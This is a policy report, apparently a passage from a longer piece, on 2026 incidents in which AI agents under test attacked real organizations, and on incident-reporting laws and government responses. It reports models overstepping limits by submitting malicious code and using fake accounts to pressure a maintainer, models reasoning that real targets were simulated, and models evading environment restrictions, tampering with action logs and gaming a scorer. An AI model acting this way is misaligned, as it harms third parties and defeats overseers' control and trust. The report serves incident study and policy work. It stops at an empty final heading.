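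The developer found that its pre-release testing had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added one. The investigation also showed a risk in using AI to search transcripts. One set of new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. The large search did find that incident again, but similar reasoning in other transcripts could mislead a model reviewing them at this scale.

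All of this is a developer's account of its own models. Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its interpretation of the worst case, but they would need access to the model to repeat the resampling.

### The AI Security Institute's replay

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has also investigated Mythos 5. On July 28, it discovered that one of its own hacking tests had gone wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI had run the test 122 times with several models, deliberately giving them internet access and switching off some of their safeguards. In 10 of those runs, a model acted against real people or organizations without authorization.

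In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behavior.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 10 runs at issue were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, and one was among the other models' 79. Internet access gave every model the opportunity, so it cannot explain a difference this large, and something about Mythos 5 must have mattered too.

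AISI's researchers built simulated copies of the test and ran the model through them. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model again frequently decided that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. This is hard to explain as simple confusion, and it agrees with what Anthropic found using a different method.

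The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, although the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5. In September, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in fully simulated scenarios before the model's release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Something peculiar to Anthropic's training is therefore unlikely to be the complete explanation.

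AISI is outside Anthropic, but it was involved in the incident because it had designed the test and connected it to the internet. It therefore had some reason to emphasize the model's failings over its own, while Anthropic had the opposite incentive. In a post about the replay study, AISI (2026) treats better isolation as essential however a model behaves, and Anthropic blamed its model's alignment as well as the setup of its own tests. Neither seems to have used the other's failings to excuse its own.

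Newer Claude models behaved better in the replays. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organizations disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models recognized that they were being tested.

### What reruns can and cannot show

Reruns show how often a model behaves in a certain way. They can also test a proposed trigger, because researchers can change one thing and keep the rest the same. For example, if researchers suspect that a model attacked because it misunderstood something, they can correct the misunderstanding and run the model again. If it attacks just as often, the misunderstanding probably wasn't the cause.

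If researchers restart a transcript many hours in, the model still has all its earlier reasoning in its context, including any argument that nothing around it is real. The rerun then tests the model's next decision, but not how it came to accept that reasoning. Starting from the beginning avoids this problem, but the model may never reach the situation that led to the harm. Complete reruns are also slow, since Anthropic's runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

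Researchers can't responsibly let a model attack real people again to see what happens, so they have to simulate the incident. This makes the results harder to interpret, because a model that says it is in a simulation is correct. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, but only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. The lower figure may reflect better judgment, more suspicion of tests or both. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world.

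Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behavior as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. Their advice seems right, since models in the original incidents also wrote this while attacking real systems. However, an attack in a simulation is not a reason to assume that the model would attack at the same rate elsewhere.

Rerunning the OpenAI incident would be even harder. Its agents influenced one another over several days, so restarting one alone would leave out the messages and assignments that drew it into the attack. Researchers would need to recreate a large group of agents inside a very secure environment, and OpenAI would have to make the withdrawn model available again.

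Even a perfect rerun shows only what a finished model does and what makes that behavior more or less likely. To find out where the tendency came from, researchers have to compare models whose training differed in a known way. METR has proposed doing this by retraining models with parts of the data removed. Neither Anthropic's work nor AISI's has traced the behavior back to its source in training.

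### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

METR may get closer to an explanation in its review at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) set out plans for the review, and the company had signed an agreement with METR by September 9. METR is to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks, which can be extended. It can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees are allowed to share confidential information with it. METR and Redwood had less access at OpenAI, where they were limited to six days and a fixed range of dates.

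METR has since published other work on Anthropic, but it addresses different questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based entirely on the company's own report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is based on much greater access, but it is about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. As of November 23, METR's list of updates showed no findings on the four incidents, though the list omits some of METR's reports.

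## When must a developer report an incident to a government?

Under reporting laws, a developer may have 72 hours to notify a government of an incident, or 24 if lives are at risk, so it often has to report before any outside investigator has reached a conclusion. METR and Redwood Research published their findings on the July incident four weeks after they began work, and Anthropic took about six weeks to revise its account of its own incidents.

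No single law covers AI incidents. Some of the rules below are specific to AI, while others concern cyberattacks or personal data and apply to an AI incident only if it involves one of these.

| Law and status | Who must report | Trigger | To whom | How fast | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 1, 2026 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incident" | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are at risk | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only |
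| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Developers of frontier models with a link to New York | "Critical safety incident" | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are at risk | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models, since August 2, 2025 | Providers of the most capable models | "Serious incident" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
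| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, main duties from December 2, 2027 | Providers of high-risk systems | "Serious incident" linked to the system | National market surveillance authority | 2 to 15 days | Set by each country |
| CIRCIA (US), final rule pending | Companies in critical infrastructure | Serious cyber incident or ransom payment | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | No set fine; CISA can issue a subpoena and go to court |
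| SEC rule (US), adopted 2023 | Listed companies | Cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | Securities and Exchange Commission, in a public filing | Four business days after the company decides it is material | Depends on the case |
| GDPR (EU), since 2018 | Companies that control personal data | Data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | National data protection authority | 72 hours | Up to 2% of worldwide turnover or €10 million, whichever is higher |
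| California's breach law | Businesses that hold residents' data | Someone acquires certain personal data without authorization | Residents, and the attorney general if there are more than 500 | 30 days; attorney general within 15 days after that | Residents can sue for damages |

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. A developer must report an incident if:

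- someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury; or
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out does not count.

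A single incident counts as "catastrophic" only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the $1 billion.

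The July break-in at Hugging Face probably doesn't meet the first three conditions, since nobody has reported an injury or damage on anything like that scale. Whether it meets the condition about deception is arguable. OpenAI's models got around restrictions on their test environment, and some aimed to tamper with the record of their own actions. But Wijk and colleagues found that the models were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer. A regulator would have to decide whether that was deception "against the frontier developer" and whether the behavior showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The exception for tests might not help OpenAI, because ExploitGym measured hacking ability, not deception.

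New York's law has almost the same definitions but a much shorter deadline. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* applies from January 1, 2027 to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. Large developers must also give the new office the names of three contacts.

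A developer is "large" if it and its affiliated companies together have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller companies that train frontier models have the same duty to report, but in both states the attorney general can seek a penalty for a missing report only from a large developer.

### The EU's staged reports

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents. Agent Liability EU's *Digital Omnibus AI Act delay explained 2026* dates the duties for general-purpose models to August 2, 2025. The European Commission began enforcing the Act a year later, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). So when the July incident happened, these providers already had to report serious incidents, but the Commission could not yet fine them for failing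 to.

The Act requires a report "without undue delay". The code of practice, which developers can choose to sign, sets specific deadlines instead. The first deadline depends on what the model did or probably did.

| Harm | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
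| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of the law on fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. According to the Future of Life Institute, the developer must also keep the records for at least five years.

Under Measures 9.2 and 9.3 of the code, the first report must cover the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's role and the response so far. The developer can add the root-cause analysis in an update once it is done, and must include it in the final report.

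OpenAI has filed a serious incident report in the EU, presumably about the July break-in. Hennis (2026) says in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act may not have required it. The requirement is unclear because the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches, whereas the code does. For a company that is unsure, filing is usually cheaper than risking a fine of 3% of turnover.

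Different rules apply to high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. A developer that only supplies the underlying model usually isn't the provider of such a system, but it becomes one if it sells the finished product. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed them when it entered into force six days earlier, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices.

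The delay's effect on incident reporting is less clear, because the reporting duty is in Article 73, in a different chapter of the Act from the main requirements for high-risk systems. A cautious provider would prepare now to report. Article 73's deadlines are similar to the code's, but it has no five-day category for cybersecurity breaches. It also allows an incomplete first report.

### Rules for cyberattacks and personal data

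The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, or CIRCIA, became law in 2022, but companies don't yet have to report under it. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. The final version went to the White House on October 1, 2026 and was still there on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA.

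AI developers may well come under the rule. Covington's *CISA town halls signal key cyber rule changes ahead* (2026) describes duties for a broad range of owners and operators in 16 sectors, including information technology, but says the final rule could change who must report. Many companies had asked CISA for a narrower rule. The US National Cyber Director has said that officials gave a lot of attention to fitting the rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

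CISA's voluntary reporting form, which it revised in November, asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. Hugging Face could have used these categories to describe its break-in, but OpenAI would have found them a poor fit because the intruder was its own model and no person had told it to attack. CISA has not said whether it will use the form under CIRCIA.

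Government contractors may also have to disclose breaches of certain sensitive government information within 72 hours, under pending rules described in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line* (Starks, 2026). This could affect developers that sell AI to federal agencies.

The SEC's rule is meant to inform investors, so companies file their reports publicly. A company must decide without unreasonable delay whether an incident is material and, if it is, file within four business days of that decision. The attorney general can allow a delay if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. The rule covers events that threaten the company's own systems or the information on them. A listed developer whose model damaged only another company's systems might therefore not have to file under this rule, even if the damage was severe.

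Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company must tell people as well as the authority if a breach puts them at high risk. It can send the authority information in phases if it doesn't have everything within 72 hours. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to authorities only for high-risk breaches.

### When the countdown starts

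Two laws with the same deadline can require reports on different days because their countdowns start at different events. California's countdown starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. New York's starts when the developer determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, whichever comes first. The EU code's starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident.

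In the July case, OpenAI's responders found an unauthorized administrator account on July 5 but did not connect their models with Hugging Face until July 20. If the events had met New York's definition and its law had been in force, OpenAI would presumably have counted the reporting deadline from July 20. A regulator might have asked whether OpenAI's staff already had enough facts on July 5 to suspect that models were getting around their controls. The phrase "reasonable belief" makes it harder for a developer to delay a report by putting off a conclusion about what happened.

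These triggers only help if someone is looking for incidents. Anthropic discovered in August that one of its models had broken into other organizations' systems in January, so even under a 24-hour deadline, a report would have come seven months after the break-in. The EU code requires developers to watch for incidents in sources such as news reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other outsiders a clear way to report them. California and New York let any member of the public report a critical safety incident directly to the state, so a victim such as Hugging Face would not have to wait for the developer to report it.

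### A worked example

Suppose a large AI developer discovers an incident at 10 a.m. on Tuesday, July 20, 2027. The company is listed on a US stock exchange and has signed the EU code. One of its released models, working as an agent inside the company, has hidden its activity from the company's monitors, broken into another firm's network and left a file of customer records there. The file contains the email addresses and passwords of people in the EU and of 600 Californians.

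The dates below depend on several assumptions:

- The developer knows by 10 a.m. that its model was responsible, and concludes that the deception meets the California and New York definitions.
- Nobody is in physical danger.
- CIRCIA's final rule is in force, covers the developer and has a 72-hour deadline. The other laws have not changed.
- Managers decide on Monday, July 26 that the incident is material to investors.
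- The developer tells the Californians on the last permitted day and resolves the incident on September 10.
- Weekends do not extend any deadline.

| Due | Recipient | What the developer needs to know by then |
|---|---|---|
| July 23, 10 a.m. | New York's new office | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model |
| July 23, 10 a.m. | CISA | Which systems were affected, when, and how the intruder got in, as far as known |
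| July 23, 10 a.m. | EU data protection authority | What kind of data, roughly how many people, the likely consequences and the response |
| July 25 | EU AI Office, first report | The harm, the victims, the chain of events and the model's role |
| July 30 | SEC | The nature, scope and timing of the incident, and its likely effect on the business |
| August 4 | California's Office of Emergency Services | The same four items as for New York |
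| August 19 | The 600 Californians | What happened and which of their data was involved |
| August 22 | EU AI Office, update | Corrections and new findings |
| September 3 | California's attorney general | A copy of the notice to residents |
| November 9 | EU AI Office, final report | A complete account, including the root cause |

If the model had put someone in imminent danger, the developer would also have had to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, by 10 a.m. on July 21. If the model had seriously and irreversibly disrupted a power grid, the first report to the AI Office would have been due on July 22.

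July 23 is the hardest day because three authorities expect reports at the same hour. They ask different questions, but the developer's answers must rest on one consistent set of facts, which is a good reason to have one law firm review all three reports. California allows 12 more days than New York but asks for the same information, so the developer would gain little by waiting.

Only the November report requires a finished explanation of why the model misbehaved. That gives an outside investigator almost 16 weeks, compared with the four weeks that METR and Redwood Research took. A security contractor has at most three days to give the developer a rough account of what the intruder reached.

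A developer might also reasonably decide that some of these laws do not apply. In *Addressing AI Harms Is Not Just an Ethics Problem*, Wallace and Burnett advise companies to record what they knew, when they knew it and why they concluded that an incident was or was not reportable. They say a regulator may care less about proving who caused the harm than about whether the company followed a reasonable and timely process. Burnett runs a company that sells software for keeping these records, but the advice is sound, particularly where the legal definition is as debatable as New York's.

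### Are short deadlines realistic?

Legislators have disagreed about the deadline for several years. According to Fisher Phillips, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed 72 hours, and SB 53 extended this to 15 days. In New York, Governor Hochul proposed copying California's 15 days and requiring a report only when an incident had definitely happened. Legislators won back the 72-hour deadline and the "reasonable belief" trigger, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

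The Frontier Model Forum argues for reporting timelines that allow thorough analysis. It warns that deadlines based on the implicit assumption that a company has finished its root-cause analysis or fully assessed the impact will lead to either "premature and unreliable reports" or an unrealistic burden on the company. Diverting engineers to paperwork while they are still trying to contain a model would also be harmful.

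But the laws above don't make that assumption about a first report. California and New York require "a short and plain statement" and let the developer amend it, while the EU code explicitly leaves the root cause for a later report. Companies have also worked under the GDPR's 72-hour deadline since 2018, although a leak of personal data is usually easier to recognize than a deceptive model.

OpenAI's conduct in July suggests 72 hours would have been enough for a basic report. It publicly disclosed its models' involvement one day after finding Hugging Face's credentials. The disclosure was incomplete, and Wijk and colleagues later revised its explanation of the models' motive. But a government that received the same information on July 21 would have known which companies were involved and roughly what had happened. That is most of what it would need to decide whether to act.

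The Forum's warning applies better to the decision whether to report at all. To judge whether a model's deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", a developer must know something about why the model deceived, which is partly a root-cause question. Anthropic at first treated its own incidents mainly as operational failures, and a developer that trusted such an early explanation could conclude in good faith that it had nothing to report.

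New York's "reasonable belief" standard reduces this problem because the developer doesn't have to be certain. It will also produce some false alarms, and the Forum worries that too many reports would hide the serious ones. That many reports seems unlikely under definitions as narrow as New York's. A developer that reports early and turns out to be wrong has some protection. Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

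A more serious weakness of the two state laws is that a developer "may" file an amended report if it learns more after its first one, but does not have to, so a state could be left with a mistaken account. The EU code requires updates, so it is better suited to incidents whose explanation is likely to change.

### What the laws miss

The largest gap is serious harm that falls below the legal threshold. Under the first of California's conditions, a developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody was injured, however valuable or dangerous the model was. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a broader definition, which includes thefts that cause damage to or loss of property. The legislature evidently considered such thefts important but did not put the same wording in the reporting duty.

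The reporting rules may also fail to cover harm during internal testing. The EU AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Most of the agents in the July incident were copies of an unreleased model, so OpenAI could argue that the exemption covered them. The Commission could reply that a test stops being internal once it reaches another company's servers, or that the remaining agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

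California and New York do cover unreleased models, and their report forms include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. Large developers must also send each state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But these summaries cover what the developer thinks could happen, so they might not mention a test that went wrong and caused modest damage.

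Near misses are mostly outside these laws too. Wallace and Burnett contrast a "harms-only" standard with one that also covers hazards, where investigators ask what could have happened and what prevented it. California and New York cover one kind of hazard, since a model's deception can be reportable before it hurts anyone. The Forum prefers voluntary sharing for near misses, but regulators would then hear only about those developers chose to share.

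The state laws also leave out many of the organizations involved. Companies that train only models below the 10^26 threshold have no duty to report. Outside organizations that run tests, such as the AI Security Institute or the partner that built Anthropic's hacking exercises, have no duty either unless they develop frontier models themselves.

Neither state's law requires a developer to tell a company that the developer's model has harmed it. OpenAI warned Hugging Face within a day of finding the credentials, but a less cooperative developer could report to the state without telling the victim. Contracts or data protection law might require a warning in some cases, but they might not apply if the victim had no contract with the developer and the attack exposed no personal data.

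### Federal proposals

President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation in December 2025, days before Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review. An executive order alone cannot repeal a state law, so developers still have to comply with California's SB 53 and prepare for New York's RAISE Act. An act of Congress could override both, and under its own terms SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

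Both states also let their agencies designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own reporting rules, and a developer can then follow it instead. CIRCIA may not qualify, because the federal standard must be intended to address catastrophic risk from AI, and CIRCIA covers cyber incidents in general.

If a suitable federal standard appears, New York will still require developers to send the state a copy of each federal report when they file it. California's law has no such requirement, so California could stop receiving incident reports directly from the many AI companies based there.

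## What do government agencies do once they are involved?

In an AI incident, a government can investigate a crime, act against the developer as a regulator, or help the companies contain the damage. After the break-in at Hugging Face, regulators were by far the most visible. Much less is public about any criminal investigation or practical help.

An agency that is helping a developer may know of other victims, recognize an attacker's servers from intelligence, or persuade a foreign company to preserve evidence. A criminal investigator can be just as useful to a company that believes it is a victim, but may start asking about the company's own staff. A regulator can demand documents and use them in a lawsuit.

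These roles are hard to keep separate. Facts that a developer gives to a friendly agency may reach a less friendly one, and courts disagree about whether showing a privileged document to the government ends the privilege. A developer's lawyers will therefore want to know where information will go before anyone hands it over.

### The powers of five agencies

| Agency | Main part | What it can offer | What it can compel |
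|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Helper | Technical advice, help on a victim's systems if invited, warnings to others at risk | Little from a private developer until CIRCIA's reporting rule takes effect |
| FBI | Criminal investigator | Information about known attackers and other victims | Records, devices and testimony, usually through a court or grand jury |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST | Helper | Tests of a model's abilities and security, under voluntary agreements | Nothing |
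| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the UK intelligence agency GCHQ | Helper | Advice, and direct support in incidents of national importance | Nothing |
| EU AI Office | Regulator | Guidance on the AI Act and its code of practice | Documents, access to a model, corrective measures and fines |

In the United States, a 2016 presidential directive set out agencies' roles in a serious cyber incident. The FBI pursues those responsible, while the cybersecurity agency helps the victim protect its systems. This division works well when the attacker and the victim are separate parties. In July, however, the "attacker" was a set of models in a US company's test, and that company needed help finding and stopping them.

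CAISI knows more about AI models than CISA does, but it mainly tests them rather than responding to incidents. The NCSC has long experience of responding to incidents, mostly conventional cyberattacks. It leaves criminal cases to the police and the National Crime Agency, and data protection to a separate regulator.

The EU AI Office has the strongest formal powers of the five. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission, acting through the Office, can demand information from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model and request access to its source code. It can also require the provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. The Commission could not yet enforce these powers when OpenAI disclosed the July incident. The powers also suit a dispute over a released model better than an emergency, because they don't let officials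 take over a developer's computers.

### The FBI and the problem of intent

According to Reuters, Hugging Face reported to the FBI that an unknown intruder had broken in. The FBI declined to comment, Combs reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026), and what it did with the information is not public.

The FBI could have used court orders to trace the accounts and servers behind the attack. But the two companies matched their evidence within four days of Hugging Face's July 16 notice, probably faster than court orders would have been.

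Prosecution seemed less likely once OpenAI had disclosed its role. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without authorization. A model can't stand trial, and Wijk and colleagues found that nobody had told the agents to attack. Parts of the law cover reckless damage, but only if the person who caused it intended the unauthorized access. Prosecutors would need evidence that OpenAI staff knew what the agents were doing and wanted it to continue. Careless testing would probably not be enough, so the question of OpenAI's responsibility has been left mainly to regulators and civil courts.

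### Alabama's subpoena

On August 3, attorneys general from Alabama and 14 other states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US state probes OpenAI over rogue AI hack* (2026), they asked the company to preserve records of the incident and halt its internal cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, a spokesperson for Alabama's attorney general could not confirm whether OpenAI had agreed.

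Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, then issued a 14-page subpoena for OpenAI's internal records about the incident and a long list of other material, including the name of every employee involved in the intrusion or the testing that led to it. The demand for names could make an internal investigation harder, because employees who expect the state to identify them may want their own lawyers before they talk.

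Alabama Attorney General Marshall is investigating whether OpenAI's failure to ensure the safety of its products broke the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act or other consumer protection laws (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). Hürriyet Daily News called it the first known state investigation to apply consumer protection law to an AI system's attack on another company. These laws fit the case awkwardly because they mainly protect customers, and Hugging Face was not harmed as a customer of OpenAI. Alabama might do better to argue that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models.

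By mid-September, OpenAI had not supplied everything Alabama wanted. Katherine Robertson, Marshall's chief counsel, said in a television interview that the state would find out what had happened and how OpenAI planned to fix it before deciding on further action (Knowles, *Katherine Robertson*, 2026). Robertson was also the Republican nominee to succeed Marshall, so she had a political reason to sound tough.

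### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September as part of a formal investigation (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He wanted more detail about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

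On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI. His two main arguments, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, are that OpenAI deceived the public by promising safeguards that it did not apply to its experimental models, and that its testing endangers critical infrastructure and the public, which would make the testing a "public nuisance" under state law. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

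The state is also seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The total depends on what a court counts as a violation. Eighty separate incidents would cost each defendant only $200,000, but the total could be far larger if the court counted every Californian who saw a misleading promise. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models could matter more than the fine.

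Bonta brought the case under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its nuisance law. The complaint's title does not mention SB 53, though the Unfair Competition Law also lets the state sue over breaches of other laws. Suing under these two laws avoids having to prove that the July incident met SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, lawyers for the California Attorney General's Office write that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. They also accuse the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. They say it answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

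OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative. A spokesperson told Boone that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI developer had identified. Both sides could be partly right, because a company can meet often with a regulator and still withhold the most important documents.

The complaint contains allegations, not findings, and one detail needs checking. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it became aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, its own alert came first, but it needed Hugging Face's evidence to connect the alert with the attack. A court can order OpenAI to produce the alerts and messages, which would show who knew what.

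### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against business practices that are unfair or deceptive to consumers. On October 14, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that often comes before a lawsuit. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the FTC asked each company about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies in a demand of more than 50 pages. The FTC also planned to make senior executives testify. Curi relies on one unnamed source. The demands are a way to gather evidence and do not mean that the FTC has found a violation.

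The inquiry also covers outside investigators. Two weeks before the demands went out, Capelouto and Gold (2026) named METR as one of the inquiry's subjects in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, and Curi's source expected further demands to other AI organizations. METR worked under an agreement with OpenAI itself rather than with its lawyers, so it might struggle to claim privilege over its notes and drafts. An employee who speaks frankly to an investigator may therefore be creating evidence for the FTC, even if OpenAI's agreement with the investigator keeps the conversation out of the published report.

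### Letters from Congress

In a July 31 letter, the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee began by asking OpenAI for a briefing to help them understand the incident (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). Both were concerned that OpenAI had failed to stop its models in real time. They also raised the problem of safeguards blocking defenders, as Hugging Face had found. An agency could help with this by quickly confirming to AI companies that a victim is genuine.

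Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI on August 10, received an answer on August 31 and rejected it on September 2. Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for and had mostly pointed to existing reports. He wrote, "Providing hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release." He also asked how often models had reached the internet without authorization and how OpenAI had classified their risk before the test, and set a new deadline of September 15.

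Casar was right that the published reports cannot replace the logs, but publishing the logs in full would be risky because they may contain stolen credentials and methods of attack. Experts working for Congress could review them confidentially, which would avoid much of that risk but would not give the public the same chance to check OpenAI's account.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September and gave OpenAI until October 1 to supply internal communications, technical information and the reasons for its leaders' decisions. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Hawley accused the company of leaving important details out of its technical report. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had investigated extensively and published what it had learned.

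Members of Congress did not base any of these letters on a claim that OpenAI broke a particular law. They were overseeing an industry that they might regulate. A letter cannot compel a company to answer. A committee can issue a subpoena, but that requires more than a letter signed by one member.

### The White House and the visa applications

By autumn, AI models had also affected the government itself. On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August. A State Department official said that none of them had been processed and that the model had not compromised the department's systems (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

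A day later, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump had just created, responded by announcing that AI companies must immediately report and remedy such incidents (Curi, Caputo and Fried, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026). The task force described this as a national security obligation but did not specify a penalty or how it would be enforced. It is uncertain whether the "mandate" is legally binding, since a week earlier OpenAI and other developers had been discussing how to carry out a nonbinding safety agreement with the same White House.

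The Force combines the three roles a government can play. Its leader is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its members include Emil Michael, a senior defense official, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC (Gibson, 2026, *US taskforce aims to regulate renamed AI*). Clayton's agencies might have intelligence that would help developers find an attacker, but the FTC was preparing to demand documents from the same developers. A company that asks the Force for help can't easily separate that help from the FTC's demands.

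### Have agencies helped to contain an AI incident?

There is little public evidence that government agencies have acted in response to AI incidents. In the July case, companies took all the containment steps on record. Casar had asked OpenAI whether it had shared information with law enforcement or any government agency, and noted that OpenAI named none in its answer.

An agency may still have helped, since agencies often keep their work with victims confidential and a company may not want to advertise it. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* that OpenAI had promised to send its technical report to the relevant authorities after finishing its review, but a report that arrives then is too late to help with containment. The UK AI Security Institute contained an AI incident within about an hour in July, but the incident was in its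 own test, so it already controlled the systems.

Some tasks in July would have suited an agency, such as searching for the copies of Hugging Face's stolen credentials that both companies missed. OpenAI also had to contact outside organizations, and by September 30 it had notified 100 of them about misbehaving models. An agency with a list of security contacts could have helped reach them and searched for others.

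### The 24-hour proposal

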